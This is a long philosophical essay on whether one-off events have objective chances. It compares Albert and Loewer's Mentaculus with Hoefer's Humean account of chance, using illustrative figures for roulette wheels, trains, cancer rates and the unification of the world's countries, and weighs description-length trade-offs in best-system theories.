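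The Mentaculus leaves out the exact initial state, so it also meets Lewis's condition that a system may not specify the outcome of anything to which it assigns a probability below 1. But it conflicts with his view that all of past history is admissible, so its defenders need something like Hoefer's reply that a complete history is inadmissible when the laws are deterministic. Jonathan Schaffer argues that intermediate chances in a deterministic world would break chance's links to credence, possibility and law. Luke Glynn replies that allowing only chances of 0 and 1 would break its link to causation, and concludes that deterministic worlds can contain intermediate chances. Whichever of them is right, the Mentaculus supplies probabilities relative to macrostates.

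### The chance of an event given the present

Suppose that M is the present macrostate of the world and A is some event. The Mentaculus gives the chance of A as

Ch(A | M) = *μ*(initial microstates that lead to both M and A) / *μ*(initial microstates that lead to M),

where *μ* is volume in phase space and only microstates compatible with the Past Hypothesis count. In other words, we keep the possible beginnings that would have produced the world as it now appears, and ask what share of them go on to produce A. The rule also applies to smaller systems. The example in *A Modest Proposal About Chance* is the probability that a baseball travelling at 40 miles per hour will break the window it hits.

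To apply the rule to an everyday event, we need to know which microstates contain it. Albert's example is a successful dinner party. We have no way to translate "the party was a success" into facts about particles, and we may never have one. So he imagines a computer that calculates how the evening unfolds from the microstate at eight o'clock and displays it as a virtual room. A simulated human judge walks around the room, listens to the guests and reports whether the party is going well. By repeating this for every possible microstate, the computer would sort them into successes and failures about as accurately as a good human judge could. The thought experiment is meant to show that the physical facts already determine which microstates contain a successful party.

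Suppose A is a one-off event, the unification of all the world's countries under one government. We can divide the possible beginnings that lead to the present macrostate into 1,000 groups of equal volume, each representing one history. (A real calculation would involve vastly more groups.) If the countries unite in 120 of these histories, the chance of A is 120/1,000 = 0.12.

The largest countries then open talks on a common constitution. This happens in only 400 of the 1,000 histories, and the countries unite in 100 of those 400, so the chance of unification is now 100/400 = 0.25. Had the talks not opened, 600 histories would have remained, with the countries uniting in 20 of them, and the chance would have dropped to about 0.03. The earlier chance is the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by the chances that the talks would and would not open: (0.4 × 0.25) + (0.6 × 0.033)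 = 0.12.

Suppose the 1,000 histories are among a million of equal volume that are compatible with the Past Hypothesis, and no countries ever exist in the others. The chance of unification was 120 in a million, or 0.00012, given only the beginning of the universe, and it is either 0 or 1 given the exact present microstate. These numbers don't contradict one another, because each is a chance given a different description of the world. When we speak of the chance now, we normally mean the chance given the present macrostate.

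The engineer's device gets its intermediate chance in the same way. If radioactive decay is fundamentally deterministic and the distribution yields the usual half-life, then one eighth, by volume, of the possible beginnings that lead to the device's macrostate at noon also lead to all three decays within the hour, so the physicist was right to put the chance at 1/8.

The account differs from Lewis's in two ways. First, the macrostate may be slightly vague. Chen notes that physicists have to choose how finely to divide phase space into macrostates, and that without an exact choice the boundaries are blurred. This vagueness is harmless for most purposes. If 10 of the 1,000 histories were borderline cases of the present macrostate, leaving them out would put the chance of unification between 110/990 and 120/990, or 0.111 and 0.121.

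The other difference is that past events can have intermediate chances now. If every trace of an ancient battle has vanished, one side wins in some of the histories that lead to the present macrostate, and the other side wins in others. Lewis would say that each side's chance of having won is already 0 or 1. Albert and Loewer could reproduce his verdict by replacing the present macrostate in the formula with the whole macroscopic history of the world so far.

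### Baseball, murder and the births of London

Albert and Loewer accept that the theory covers everyday and historical events. In a note, Albert considers the propositions that the New York Yankees will win baseball's World Series in 2097 and that "the zodiac killer was Mary Tyler Moore". The Zodiac killer, who murdered several people in California in the late 1960s, was never identified, and Moore was a television actress. The Mentaculus assigns a definite probability to both propositions as a matter of fundamental law. Albert credits several colleagues, including the physicist Sheldon Goldstein and the philosopher Tim Maudlin, with the worry that no law of physics could be so specific, or that we could never have good reason to believe one that was. He doesn't try to exempt such propositions, and suspects that every version of the theory will face the "awkwardness" of giving the Moore hypothesis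 a probability.

In his 2001 paper, Loewer requires only that probabilities "sometimes apply to particular events". In the interview with Carroll, he goes further and says that the initial distribution and the dynamics yield "the probabilities of everything". Carroll asks whether probability makes sense even if things happen only once, and Loewer says it does, because probability helps unify what goes on in the actual world.

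Albert's fullest historical example concerns births. In the early eighteenth century, the Scottish physician John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of the previous 82 years. If a male and a female majority had been equally likely each year, the probability of this run would have been about 1 in 5 × 10^24. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that tracing every conception particle by particle would not explain the pattern, because the pattern could still be a gigantic coincidence. He prefers an explanation from the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher. If one sex is scarce at maturity, parents who tend to produce that sex have more grandchildren, so natural selection pushes the adult ratio towards equality. More boys than girls die before puberty, so an equal adult ratio requires more boys to be born.

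Albert accepts Fisher's explanation but thinks physics contains it. We start with the uniform distribution, evolve it under the laws to the end of 1623, and keep only the possibilities that contain our galaxy, the Earth, life, human beings and cities. If Fisher is right, the resulting distribution makes 82 years of male majorities likely. A fact is a coincidence only if it is improbable, and the Mentaculus contains the probabilities needed to judge whether it is.

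### The existence of a chance and our knowledge of it

Albert writes that calculating the distribution for 1623 is "plainly, permanently, out of the question". A single everyday object contains roughly 10^23 particles, so its phase space has about 6 × 10^23 dimensions, and the calculation would have to cover every possible beginning of the entire universe.

Probably nobody could know the chance of unification, but it doesn't follow that there is no such chance. If the Mentaculus is the best system, and the descriptions of M and A pick out reasonably definite regions of phase space, then the ratio of volumes has a value, just as there was an exact number of leaves on Earth at noon on 1 January 1800.

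We can still estimate some chances indirectly. For coins and births, frequencies are a good guide. Albert suggests that natural selection has also given us a crude, largely unconscious feel for the distribution, since animals that expected rocks to turn into statuettes would not have survived long. Neither source helps much with a one-off event such as the unification of the world's countries. The reason for saying that such an event has a chance is the distribution's success with ice, dust and pencils, but we can infer very little from that success about what the chance is. Hoefer also doubts that chances derived from microphysics would be reliable guides to large-scale events, even if we could calculate them.

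### Would another distribution fit better?

Frigg objects that the uniform distribution may not belong to the best system, because other distributions fit the actual history better. The uniform distribution spreads its probability over every initial microstate compatible with the Past Hypothesis, so a distribution concentrated around the actual initial microstate would make the actual history more probable.

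The objection matters for one-off events because their chances could change completely. Suppose the countries unite in all of a particular 100 of our 1,000 histories, and the actual history is one of those 100. A distribution that assigned zero probability to the other 900 would make the actual history ten times as probable and raise the chance of unification from 0.12 to 1.

A Humean can reply that the better fit makes the system less simple. On the minimum description length measure, doubling the fit saves one binary digit, but the new system must also specify which half of the possible beginnings contains the actual one, and that usually takes one digit. A tenfold improvement saves about 3.3 digits, and specifying the right tenth generally takes about as many. So there is normally no net gain unless the favoured region has a very short description. In that case, physicists would probably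 have discovered a new law about the early universe, and the Humean should be happy to add it to the Past Hypothesis.

This reply assumes that nobody can make the favoured region simple to describe just by inventing a short name for it. Lewis's fixed vocabulary of fundamental properties rules that out. Loewer tells Carroll that he does not need Lewis's special class of properties, so he has to find another standard of simplicity, perhaps one based on the language physicists use. Frigg's objection is therefore a bigger problem for Loewer than it would have been for Lewis.

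A smooth distribution that is only slightly uneven is harder to exclude, since a short formula could describe it. Albert points out that many smooth distributions would support thermodynamics equally well. The microstates that lead to bizarre behaviour seem to lie in tiny clusters scattered all over phase space, so that any sizeable region contains about the same proportion of them. Any smooth distribution therefore gives bizarre behaviour about the same probability. Such distributions also all give a well-tossed coin a chance of heads very close to 1/2.

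Albert therefore considers a more cautious theory, which includes only the probabilities on which all the smooth distributions agree. If they gave the unification of the world's countries probabilities of 0.119, 0.120 and 0.121, the theory could still assign it a chance of about 0.12. If they gave 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30, the theory would not assign the event a chance. Albert suspects that the distributions agree closely even about the Zodiac killer, but he does not prove it. There is some reason to share his suspicion about distant future events, because small differences in initial conditions tend to grow, which should scatter the relevant histories finely through phase space. Nobody has shown that this happens for wars, elections or unifications, so the claim that every such event has one definite chance is less secure than the same claim about coin tosses.

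Another challenge starts from Albert and Loewer's view that a system's strength depends partly on how useful it is to us. *From Arbuthnot to Boltzmann* (2022) argues that, if so, the best system should also include the laws of sciences such as biology and economics. An event might then have one chance according to economics and another according to physics. Albert denies that both could be correct. If an economic explanation is correct, the Mentaculus must also make the outcome likely, given the same starting conditions. If it doesn't, the economics, the physics or both are wrong. His position is coherent, but it rests on his conjecture that the distribution works as well for economies as it does for objects such as pencils.

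### What the number means for a single event

In *Reviving Frequentism*, Hubert (2020) objects that the Humean Mentaculus leaves the probability of a single event unexplained. We know how to calculate 120/1,000, but it is not obvious what we can infer from this fraction about an event that either will or won't happen, in a universe that began only once.

Hubert's alternative relies on typicality. Behaviour is typical if almost all possible initial conditions lead to it. For a long series of coin tosses, almost all initial conditions lead to heads about half the time, and Hubert takes this to be what a probability of 1/2 for heads means. Hubert uses the measure of volume only to separate large sets of initial conditions from small ones, so its intermediate values have no meaning of their own. Hubert accepts that some ordinary talk of probability will need a different explanation, and considers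 this an advantage of the theory.

On this approach, melting ice is typical, but the unification of the world's countries is neither typical nor atypical, because it occurs in 12% of the histories. It also isn't part of a long series, so it has no typical frequency. Hubert can say that a one-off event is practically certain or practically impossible, but not that its probability is 0.12.

Loewer's remark about unification suggests how a Humean might answer. The distribution is justified by how well it describes the mosaic as a whole, and the 0.12 follows from it rather than being added separately for one event. This explains why the best system contains the number, but not why someone who cares only about this event should take it into account. Loewer needs the Principal Principle to explain that.

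Heather Demarest offers a less Humean explanation, on which the universe's beginning was a real chance event, the only one in a deterministic world. All later chances derive from it by the conditional-measure rule. The chance of unification is still 0.12, but the number now reflects how likely the universe was to begin in one way or another, not how well a distribution summarises events. Albert thinks that such an initial chance makes no sense if chances are tendencies or propensities, because a tendency leads from one state to a later one and no state preceded the universe's beginning. Demarest could reply that a chance event need not have anything before it, but she would then have to explain what such a chance is without the usual picture of a situation tending towards an outcome. McCoy, who discusses both Demarest and Loewer, doubts that we can yet say whether the universe had a chance.

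Quantum mechanics may make the initial distribution unnecessary. In the GRW theory, random collapses of the wave function occur everywhere at a fixed rate, and Albert argues that no initial microstate could then make it likely that a rock will turn into statuettes. The theory would still need the Past Hypothesis but not the Statistical Postulate. It would give an event a probability relative to each possible initial microstate, and Albert expects these probabilities to be almost identical. Unification would still have a chance, but that chance would come from the collapses rather than from a probability distribution over initial microstates.

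Chen has developed a quantum variant called the Wentaculus. It represents the fundamental state of the universe by a density matrix, which physicists more often use when they are unsure which wave function a system has. Under the Past Hypothesis, the universe's actual initial state is one simple density matrix, so there is no range of initial quantum states over which to spread a probability. Chen argues that this makes worries about the initial distribution less pressing. Intermediate chances then come from the collapses in GRW's version of quantum mechanics, and from a distribution over the particles' initial positions in Bohm's. Bohm's version therefore still faces the question of what such a distribution means for a single universe.

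## Hoefer: chances as stable patterns that are useful to us

On Albert and Loewer's theory, the unification of the world's countries has a chance, but nobody could ever calculate it. The philosopher of science Carl Hoefer starts from the probabilities that people such as gamblers, doctors and engineers know and use. He takes these to be stable patterns in the Humean mosaic and counts them as chances because they help people with limited information decide what to expect. On his account, an event has a chance only if it falls under such a pattern, so some one-off events have chances and others don't.

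Hoefer set out the theory in his 2007 paper and expanded it in *Chance in the World* (2019). He calls it "Humean objective chance", but he is a Humean only about chance. The theory allows laws and causes that are more than patterns in the mosaic, as long as they are not probabilistic.

### Patterns instead of propensities

In *Objective chance* (2016), Hoefer explains why he rejects propensities. Suppose a device has a primitive chance of 0.4 to produce a certain outcome. Hoefer asks what would be different about the world if the chance were 0.55. A propensity theorist can't answer that the outcome would occur 55% of the time, because frequencies can differ from chances. The theorist could say that the frequency in a long series of trials would very probably be close to 55%, but "very probably" refers to another chance, which also needs explaining.

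Some philosophers have tried to identify the chance of an outcome with the proportion of possible futures in which it occurs. Hoefer repeats Bas van Fraassen's objection that even if the outcome occurs in 55% of possible futures, only one of them becomes actual, and we have no reason to think that the outcome will occur in 55% of the trials in that future.

The question is easier to answer if a chance is a pattern in actual events. Hoefer compares it to a shade of grey in a black-and-white photograph. Each grain is either black or white, but about 40% of the grains in any large area of an evenly grey wall might be white. One patch of 12 grains might contain eight white ones and another only two, but close to 40% of the 360 grains in 30 such patches will be white. The greyness is an objective feature of the photograph, and it doesn't require each grain to have had a tendency of strength 0.4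 to turn out white.

### A best system of chances alone

Hoefer gives the chances a best system of their own, whereas Lewis's best system has to supply the laws and the chances together. The candidates are collections of rules such as "a fair coin, properly tossed, has a chance of 1/2 of landing heads". The rules can use any vocabulary people find useful, so they can cover penalty kicks and trains as well as uranium atoms. Hoefer does not require the rules to follow from the laws of physics.

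Hoefer keeps Lewis's three virtues but interprets them differently. Strength is the range of phenomena a system covers, not how much detail it gives about them. If one system covers coins and trains and another covers coins and diseases, a third that covers all three is stronger than either. Simplicity depends mostly on whether people can discover and use the rules. For fit, he adopts Elga's test of typicality. He gives strength and fit much more weight than simplicity, and accepts that a full list of the chance rules for our world might be very long, though not absurdly so. The list might include a rule about a single railway service, which could never be one of Lewis's axioms.

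For Hoefer, "best" means best for creatures like us, so nearby events matter more than distant ones. He thinks that uranium-235's chance of decaying around here would be the same even if it decayed at a very different rate in the far future, or in some larger and very remote part of the universe.

### Why every chance needs a setup

A Humean can think of an ordinary law as a regularity of the form "whenever F, G". Hoefer's chance rules have the form "whenever S, the chance of A is *x*", where S is a chance setup, such as a coin toss, and A is one of its possible outcomes.

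Hoefer supports his case against Lewis's time index with a bet on a past toss. Suppose he tossed a fair coin yesterday, wrote the result on a slip of paper, and now offers a bet on it. Someone who hasn't seen the slip should have a credence of 1/2 in heads and can reasonably bet either way, but would be foolish to let Hoefer choose the sides. Reading the slip would provide inadmissible information, just as seeing tomorrow's toss in a reliable crystal ball would. Hoefer concludes that past and future differ in how much we usually know about them, not in the chances.

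Without Lewis's all-inclusive setup, the history of the world so far, Hoefer has to state the setup explicitly, and he writes the usual rule for conditional probability as

Ch(A | B and S) = Ch(A and B | S) / Ch(B | S).

If S is the roll of a fair die, B is an even number and A is a six, the chance of a six given an even number is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. Every term includes S, because the die has no chances apart from some setup. The setup itself may have no well-defined chance of occurring. Following the philosopher Alan Hájek, Hoefer says that a coin has a chance of 1/2 of landing heads if someone tosses it, but that there is typically no well-defined chance that the person will toss it.

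### Random-looking events and stable machines

Hoefer relies on what he calls the Stochasticity Postulate, his claim that at many scales, and especially at the microscopic scale, events in our world look random but have a stable distribution over time. Events can look random however they are produced, so digits that a computer generates by a fixed rule can qualify. Hoefer admits that nobody has a perfect definition of randomness, particularly for short sequences, but thinks that we can roughly recognise it in long ones. What matters for his purposes is that someone betting on the next part of the sequence can do no better than follow the overall distribution.

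Some devices turn random-looking inputs into outcomes with definite chances. Hoefer calls them stochastic nomological machines, adapting the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's term "nomological machine" for a stable mechanism that produces a regularity. A person tossing a coin counts as one if the coin is a fairly uniform disc that rises at least a foot and spins many times, nobody tries to control how it lands, and the force varies enough from toss to toss. Young children's tosses often don't count, because the coin may turn over only once.

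The mathematician Persi Diaconis modelled this machine using Newtonian physics. In a simple case, a coin starts heads up and someone catches it at the same height half a second later. At 20 turns per second it makes ten full turns and shows heads, while at 21 it makes ten and a half and shows tails. The rates that produce heads therefore form bands one turn per second wide, separated by equally wide bands that produce tails. If people's spin rates are scattered over many bands, about half of their tosses land heads. Newton's laws fix the result of every toss, but the tosses still show the pattern that Hoefer calls a chance of 1/2. Frigg and Hoefer's *Determinism and chance from a Humean perspective* therefore treats coins and dice as both deterministic and chancy.

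Hoefer also imagines a machine that tosses a coin in the same way every time, onto a surface so soft that the coin can't bounce. The coin lands heads unless a vibration or a draught interferes. An engineer might produce a chance of heads of, say, 0.9 by letting in just enough disturbance. It would be hard to keep the chance there, because the frequency would drift towards 1 if the shielding worked too well and towards 0.5 if it let in too much. A radium atom's chance of decaying stays stable without any shielding.

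Hoefer thinks a stable, random-looking pattern is sometimes enough for a chance to exist, even if no machine produces it and nobody can explain where it comes from.

### From roulette wheels to cancer

Hoefer holds that the chance of 00 on a roulette wheel with 43 slots would be 1/43, even if nobody has ever built one. The slots would all have the same shape and size. The ball would first touch the wheel at an unpredictable point and with a varying speed, tiny differences in its path would send it to different slots, and footsteps and air currents would disturb it further. Existing wheels share these features, and their results are spread evenly over the slots. The best system therefore contains a general rule that each slot on a well-made wheel with *N* slots has a chance of 1/*N*, at least within a sensible range of sizes. Hoefer suspects that this rule is an instance of a wider one about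 symmetrical devices that amplify small differences, which would also cover dice and lottery drums.

The rule can even override a wheel's own record. Suppose somebody does build a 43-slot wheel, people spin it only 800 times in all of history, and 00 comes up 32 times. The frequency is 1/25, but Hoefer would still put the chance at 1/43, because luck can skew a small sample. If the number of spins were large enough and the discrepancy serious enough, though, the best system would have to use the frequency instead.

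Hoefer's example of a true one-off is a roulette wheel with 234 slots that is only ever spun once. The frequency of 00 on that wheel can only be 0 or 1, but according to Hoefer, the chance is 1/234 wherever the ball lands. It is the only spin of a 234-slot wheel, but it is also one of a vast number of roulette spins, and the best system's rule covers roulette wheels in general.

Hoefer's morning train, the 09:37, has no such symmetry. He assumes that no stochastic nomological machine governs its arrivals, so if it has a chance of arriving within three minutes of its scheduled time, that chance must come from the pattern of arrivals alone. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the train is punctual about 80% of the time, year after year, and that the late arrivals are scattered irregularly. Then its chance of being on time is 0.8. Hoefer would also allow the chance to change slowly over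 the years, if the change could be described neatly.

Suppose instead that the train is almost always on time on Mondays and almost always late on Fridays, and that on other days its punctuality varies between 95% in some years and 50% in others. The train still has an overall on-time frequency, perhaps 65%. Hoefer thinks there is then probably no such thing as the chance of the train being on time. Anyone who relied on the 65% on a Friday, or during a bad year, would have been badly misled. There could still be a chance of being on time for a narrower setup, such as the 09:37 on a Monday, if its record were stable enough.

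With breast cancer, the difficulty is that one person can fall under several setups. Hoefer considers a Mrs K, a randomly selected woman of 39 from the New Brunswick area. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60 in 100,000 women of her age develop breast cancer within a year. The rate is 50 in 100,000 among the 60% who have breast-fed a child for at least six months, and 75 in 100,000 among the rest. If all three rates are stable and random-looking over history, each is a chance. (Since cancer rates rose in Western countries during the twentieth century, Hoefer thinks that real chances of this kind probably have to vary with time.)

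Philosophers tend to assume that the chance for the narrower group cancels the one for the wider group. Hoefer keeps both, because people often need a probability without knowing who has breast-fed. Someone who knows only Mrs K's age should use 60 in 100,000. Someone who knows all three rates and that she has breast-fed should use 50 in 100,000, because this knowledge bears on her prospects other than through the wider chance and is therefore inadmissible with respect to it.

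This solves the reference class problem when one group lies inside another. It helps less with the man who has a heart condition and has never smoked, because neither of those groups lies inside the other. If he knows both facts about himself, each is inadmissible with respect to the chance based on the other. He therefore can't rely on either chance unless there is also a stable rate for men who have the condition and have never smoked.

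Mrs K might prefer to know her personal chance of getting cancer from now on. Hoefer says she can't, because one person's life does not contain enough events to form the required pattern. A personal chance would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from the physics of her body's particles. Hoefer thinks one can reasonably doubt whether such a chance exists, and since nobody could find out its value, he concludes that for science, public policy and personal planning it "may as well not exist".

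### When a one-off event has a chance

These cases imply that a one-off event has a chance if and only if it is a possible outcome of a setup that the best system covers. The system covers a setup either because of a symmetry, as with the 234-slot wheel, or because a wider pattern includes the setup.

For Hoefer, chances also include any probabilities that follow from the system's basic rules by logic and the axioms of probability. He can therefore agree with Lewis that the engineer's device, which fires if three atoms all decay within an hour, has a chance of 1/8 of firing. This requires the system's rules to include the independence of separate decays, and the random-looking pattern of decays is a good reason to include it.

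On this rule, a single-case chance is always generic. A gambler's next toss of a fair coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, as does the one after it, and nothing in the best system distinguishes the two. In *A Modest Proposal About Chance*, Hoefer starts with general probabilities and applies them to particular events. Philosophers who want a chance that belongs to this toss alone, given the exact motion of the thumb and the air, will feel that he has changed the subject. He replies that if coin tosses are deterministic, such a chance would be 0 or 1, and the familiar 1/2 would be merely someone's credence.

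A promotion at work is a more typical one-off event than a spin of a giant roulette wheel. In Hoefer's example, Bob works at an advertising firm and has just impressed some important clients with a presentation. His colleague Lisa tells him that he has really upped his chances of getting that promotion. Taken literally, she means that his promotion had an objective chance, which has now risen. Hoefer thinks it is better to read her as describing her own credence, which has gone up because of the presentation. Her remark can be sensible even if the promotion never had an objective chance.

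The unification of the world's countries seems to be in the same position. It has happened at most once, no symmetry divides the possibilities into equal cases, and it belongs to no larger class of similar events with a stable frequency. Hoefer has doubts about chances derived from microphysics, so he would probably not accept the chance that Albert and Loewer's account assigns to it.

The American presidential election of 2020 is harder to classify. It is one of about sixty such elections and one of thousands of national elections. Whether it had a chance depends on whether some description of it, such as "an election in which the president is seeking a second term", picks out a class with a stable and random-looking record. Sixty elections over more than two centuries may be too few and too varied to have such a record. Hoefer's theory at least identifies the relevant description as whichever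 one appears in a rule of the best system.

The domain of chance therefore has gaps. Hoefer thinks Lewis was wrong to assume, as he sometimes did, that every proposition has a chance of being true. In Hoefer's view, which propositions have chances depends on what patterns the world happens to contain, and for many propositions there may be no objective probability that a rational person has to follow. An event in a gap has no chance value at all, so people have to base their credences about it on whatever other evidence they have. A chance of 0, by contrast, would be a reason to rule the event out, or nearly so.

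When an event has no defined chance, events that depend on it can also lack one. A coin has a chance of 1/2 of landing heads if Bob tosses it, but if there is no defined chance that Bob will toss it, there is also none that he will toss it and get heads. Many historical events depend on a series of steps, some of which are free decisions or unprecedented circumstances. Even if most of the steps had well-established chances, one step without a chance could leave the whole series without one. The chance of the series might still have an upper limit, since a series can't be more probable than any of its steps, but only if the system assigns the series a probability.

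### How much vagueness is acceptable?

Critics can object that Hoefer never says exactly which patterns count. "Stable" and "random-looking" are matters of degree, and he concedes that no clear and non-arbitrary line separates genuine chances from mere frequencies. He replies that a precise definition isn't necessary. Any definition of "automobile" would also be vague at many points, but automobiles still exist. A setup only has to clearly include many events and clearly exclude many others.

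The comparison works well for coins and dice but is less reassuring for one-off events, because so many of them are borderline cases. A 234-slot wheel is obviously similar to an ordinary one in every way that matters. A new type of rocket on its only flight resembles earlier rockets in only some respects, and Hoefer has no rule for how much similarity is enough. So it may be indeterminate whether the launch has a chance of failing, however much we learn about rockets.

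The philosopher Claus Beisbart raises a related objection to Lewis's hope that one system would be far ahead of its rivals. He argues that in statistical mechanics no system is clearly the best by the standards of simplicity, strength and fit. Dardashti, Glynn and colleagues (2014), in *Unsharp Humean chances in statistical physics*, reply that a Humean can accept unsharp chances. If the leading systems gave an event probabilities between 0.11 and 0.13, for example, its chance could be that whole range rather than a single number.

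Hoefer could say the same about rules that compete in his system, and for most decisions a narrow range would be as good as a single number. But this handles only disagreement about how large a chance is. If one good system covers the rocket launch and an equally good one omits it, there is no range to report. A Humean would then have to say that it is indeterminate whether the launch has a chance. That seems acceptable, though it means the division between events with chances and events without them is not always sharp.

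### Best for whom?

The other main worry is that chances stop being objective if the best system is the best one for us. A being that could measure the exact speed and spin of every coin would have no use for the rule that half of them land heads, so its best system might leave the rule out. Whether a coin toss has a 1/2 chance of landing heads would then seem to depend on whose needs we consider.

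Hoefer accepts that his chances are "more agent-centric and less Platonically objective" than propensities would be. He thinks this is acceptable because he finds it unclear what a propensity is or how anyone could measure one. He can also point out that human interests don't create the patterns. His example is a school yearbook with photographs of all the pupils in alphabetical order. If there are about 25 girls to every 23 boys on each page, that regularity is there whether or not anybody looks for it. Our interests influence which patterns go into the system, but they can't make the chance 0.8 when the frequency is 0.2.

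This defence is strongest when there is a long record of outcomes. The 234-slot wheel has produced only one result, and the value 1/234 comes from grouping that wheel with others. Beings who found a different grouping more useful might extend their rules differently, and no frequency for that wheel could show that they were wrong. But they would have to ignore the physical similarities between the wheels, including the equal slots and the ball's sensitivity to small disturbances. Those similarities are facts about the mosaic, so the grouping is far from arbitrary. Still, human purposes play a larger part in settling the chance of a one-off event than the chance of an ordinary coin toss.

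Hildebrand, in *The Ideology of Pragmatic Humeanism*, raises a different problem for Humeans who define the best system by our goals, abilities and limitations. Hildebrand argues that some of these concepts involve more than the bare facts of the mosaic. An ability, for instance, concerns what a person could do, not only what they do. A Humean who wants to explain all facts about what could happen in terms of the mosaic can't take abilities for granted.

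Hildebrand argues against a theory of laws, and the argument threatens Hoefer less because he has no objection to ordinary abilities and causal powers. He only has to avoid abilities that are themselves probabilistic. This is not trivial, since being able to predict something often means getting it right most of the time. He would need to describe such an ability in terms of a person's actual record of success, the same kind of fact he uses for trains.

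## Whether a summary gains anything by covering a one-off event

If Hoefer's 234-slot roulette wheel, the engineer's device and the unification of the world's countries have chances at all, each chance follows from a rule about something wider, such as roulette wheels in general, radioactive atoms or the beginning of the universe. But a system could also contain a statement about one event alone, such as "the chance that the world's countries unite is 0.12". If the best system contained statements like this, a one-off event could have a chance without belonging to any wider pattern. The best system contains them only if the gain in strength and fit is worth the loss of simplicity.

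### What a probability costs and what it saves

Lewis gave no rule for weighing the virtues against each other, but the minimum description length framework, which Schwarz likens to Lewis's approach, provides one. It measures both a theory and the record of events in bits (binary digits) and favours the shortest total. An outcome with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to record, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, about 3.3 bits for 1/10 and only 0.15 bits for 9/10. A theory that gives high probabilities to what actually happens therefore shortens the record. Schwarz also likens Rissanen's denial that statisticians should look for a true probability distribution that generated their data to Lewis's denial that hidden chances generate the events of history.

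The figures that follow only illustrate the trade-off, since Lewis never adopted this measure. Suppose history contains a million events of some kind, and 100,000 of them have a certain outcome. A system with no rule for these events can treat each one as the toss of a fair coin, which takes 1 bit per event and a million bits in all. A system with a clause that gives the outcome a probability of 0.1 needs an average of

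−(0.1 × log₂ 0.1) − (0.9 × log₂ 0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

per event. The clause therefore saves about 0.53 bits per event, or some 531,000 bits in all. If it is 100 letters long and each letter takes five bits, it costs 500 bits to state, so it pays for itself about a thousand times over.

A clause that covers fewer events saves fewer bits in total but stays the same length. At a frequency of 0.1, a 500-bit clause must cover about 940 events to save as many bits as it adds. At a frequency of 0.4, which is closer to the fair-coin default, it saves only 0.03 bits per event and must cover about 17,000.

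A one-off event with two possible outcomes takes 1 bit to record without any clause, so no clause can save more than 1 bit, and it saves the full bit only if it gives the actual outcome a probability of 1. A clause that gave unification a chance of 0.12 would save 0.82 bits if the countries never united, and would add 2.06 bits if they did. The clause would also have to identify the event, and picking out one kind of event from a list of a thousand takes about 10 bits, not counting the bits needed to state the probability.

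An event with more possible outcomes takes more bits to record, but a summary still saves no bits overall by stating which outcome occurred. For example, recording where the ball lands on a 234-slot wheel takes about 7.9 bits. If the summary included a clause naming the winning slot, those bits wouldn't have to be recorded separately, but the clause would have to contain the same 7.9 bits.

A special probability for a one-off event would be worse than stating the outcome, even if identifying the event took no bits. Stating the outcome takes 1 bit. A probability clause would need at least 1 bit to indicate which outcome it favoured, and we would still have to record what happened. Lewis's rules do not let a system both state the outcome and give it a special probability. Schwarz mentions, in another context, that some statisticians mark down a theory if its constants can be adjusted to fit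 many different patterns of data. They would also object to a special chance for one event, since it is a constant that can be set near 0 or 1 to fit whatever happens.

On this measure, a one-off event has a chance between 0 and 1 only if laws that the system includes for other reasons imply one. The Mentaculus is the extreme case, since all its chances follow from one probability distribution and the dynamical laws.

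A single outcome is also unlikely to overturn such a chance. If the engineer's device fires, recording that outcome takes 3 bits under the decay law, which gives it a probability of 1/8, and 1 bit if the device is exempt from the law. The exemption would therefore save 2 bits, but it might take hundreds of bits to write. A 500-bit exemption would shorten the summary only if the law had given the actual outcome a chance below about 10^−150. So the device had a 1/8 chance of firing whether or not it fired.

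### Other measures of strength

On the description-length measure, a clause gets credit for every event it covers. Hoefer measures strength by how many kinds of phenomena a system covers, and the two measures can give different results for rare events. Suppose a kind of event occurs 200 times in history, with one outcome at a stable frequency of 0.1. A clause about it would save about 106 bits, so adding a 500-bit clause would make the total description longer. Hoefer would probably include the clause anyway, because he thinks elegance should not outweigh even a modest increase in strength.

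If strength were all that mattered, Hoefer's system would contain a clause for every one-off event in history, since a kind with one member is still a kind. But one outcome gives the system no basis for choosing an intermediate chance. If the event happened, fit favours 0.7 over 0.3, 0.9 over 0.7, and 1 over 0.9. Hoefer also wants chances that people can use and confirm, and nobody could confirm a chance of 0.7 from a single outcome. He therefore agrees with the description-length verdict against special clauses for one-off events, although he disagrees with it about events that happen a few dozen or a few hundred times.

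Neither strength nor simplicity measures how much an event matters to people. In *How to Be Humean*, Ismael (2015) argues that the standards for the best system have to be relative to human abilities and ends. Friend (2022) describes a wider "pragmatic turn", in which Humeans supplement or replace strength and simplicity with more practical virtues. On such a view, one war might deserve more space in the system than many radioactive decays.

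Suppose we give one war the weight of a thousand ordinary events. A clause about it could then save up to 1,000 bits, twice as many as it takes to write the clause. It would save all 1,000 by stating whether the war happens, but only about 850 by giving the actual outcome a probability of 0.9. Similarly, if the person in Albert's story had asked God about the war, the most useful answer would have been yes or no. Ismael adds that limited beings must be able to discover the information that goes into the system, and they can't discover the outcome of a future war by looking. They might be able to work out a probability from earlier wars or from the laws of physics, but that probability would again be a by-product of wider patterns.

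A more radical challenge is that a best system should never sacrifice strength for simplicity. John Roberts, Marc Lange and James Woodward have separately argued that scientists don't do this, and many Humeans have found the claim persuasive. Linnemann and Michels (2025), in *Laws of Nature as Results of a Trade-Off*, find some support for it in automated scientific discovery, where theories are chosen using a threshold for a single virtue. If strength always came first, the length of a clause about unification would be no reason to leave it out.

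*Sacrificing strength in the best systems account* (2025) replies that scientists can systematise only their own experience, whereas the best system has to systematise the entire world. This difference is especially important for one-off events. A physicist can ignore a unique event that has nothing to do with the experiment, but every event falls within the scope of a system for the whole of history, and almost everything is unique if we describe it in enough detail. A system that never gave up strength would grow into a complete list of what happens, which would mention every one-off event but give none of them an intermediate chance. Humeans therefore need to trade some strength for simplicity, but if scientific practice does not determine how much, they have to find some other basis for deciding.

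### The language of the summary

All these lengths depend on the language we write the theory in. Someone could shorten the clause about unification by inventing a one-letter word for it. But switching between general-purpose languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of the instructions for translating one language into the other. If those instructions take 1,000 bits, the switch could easily erase a saving of one bit, but not a saving of 531,000. A chance that depended on a special clause for one event would therefore be far more sensitive to our choice of language than the chance of heads.

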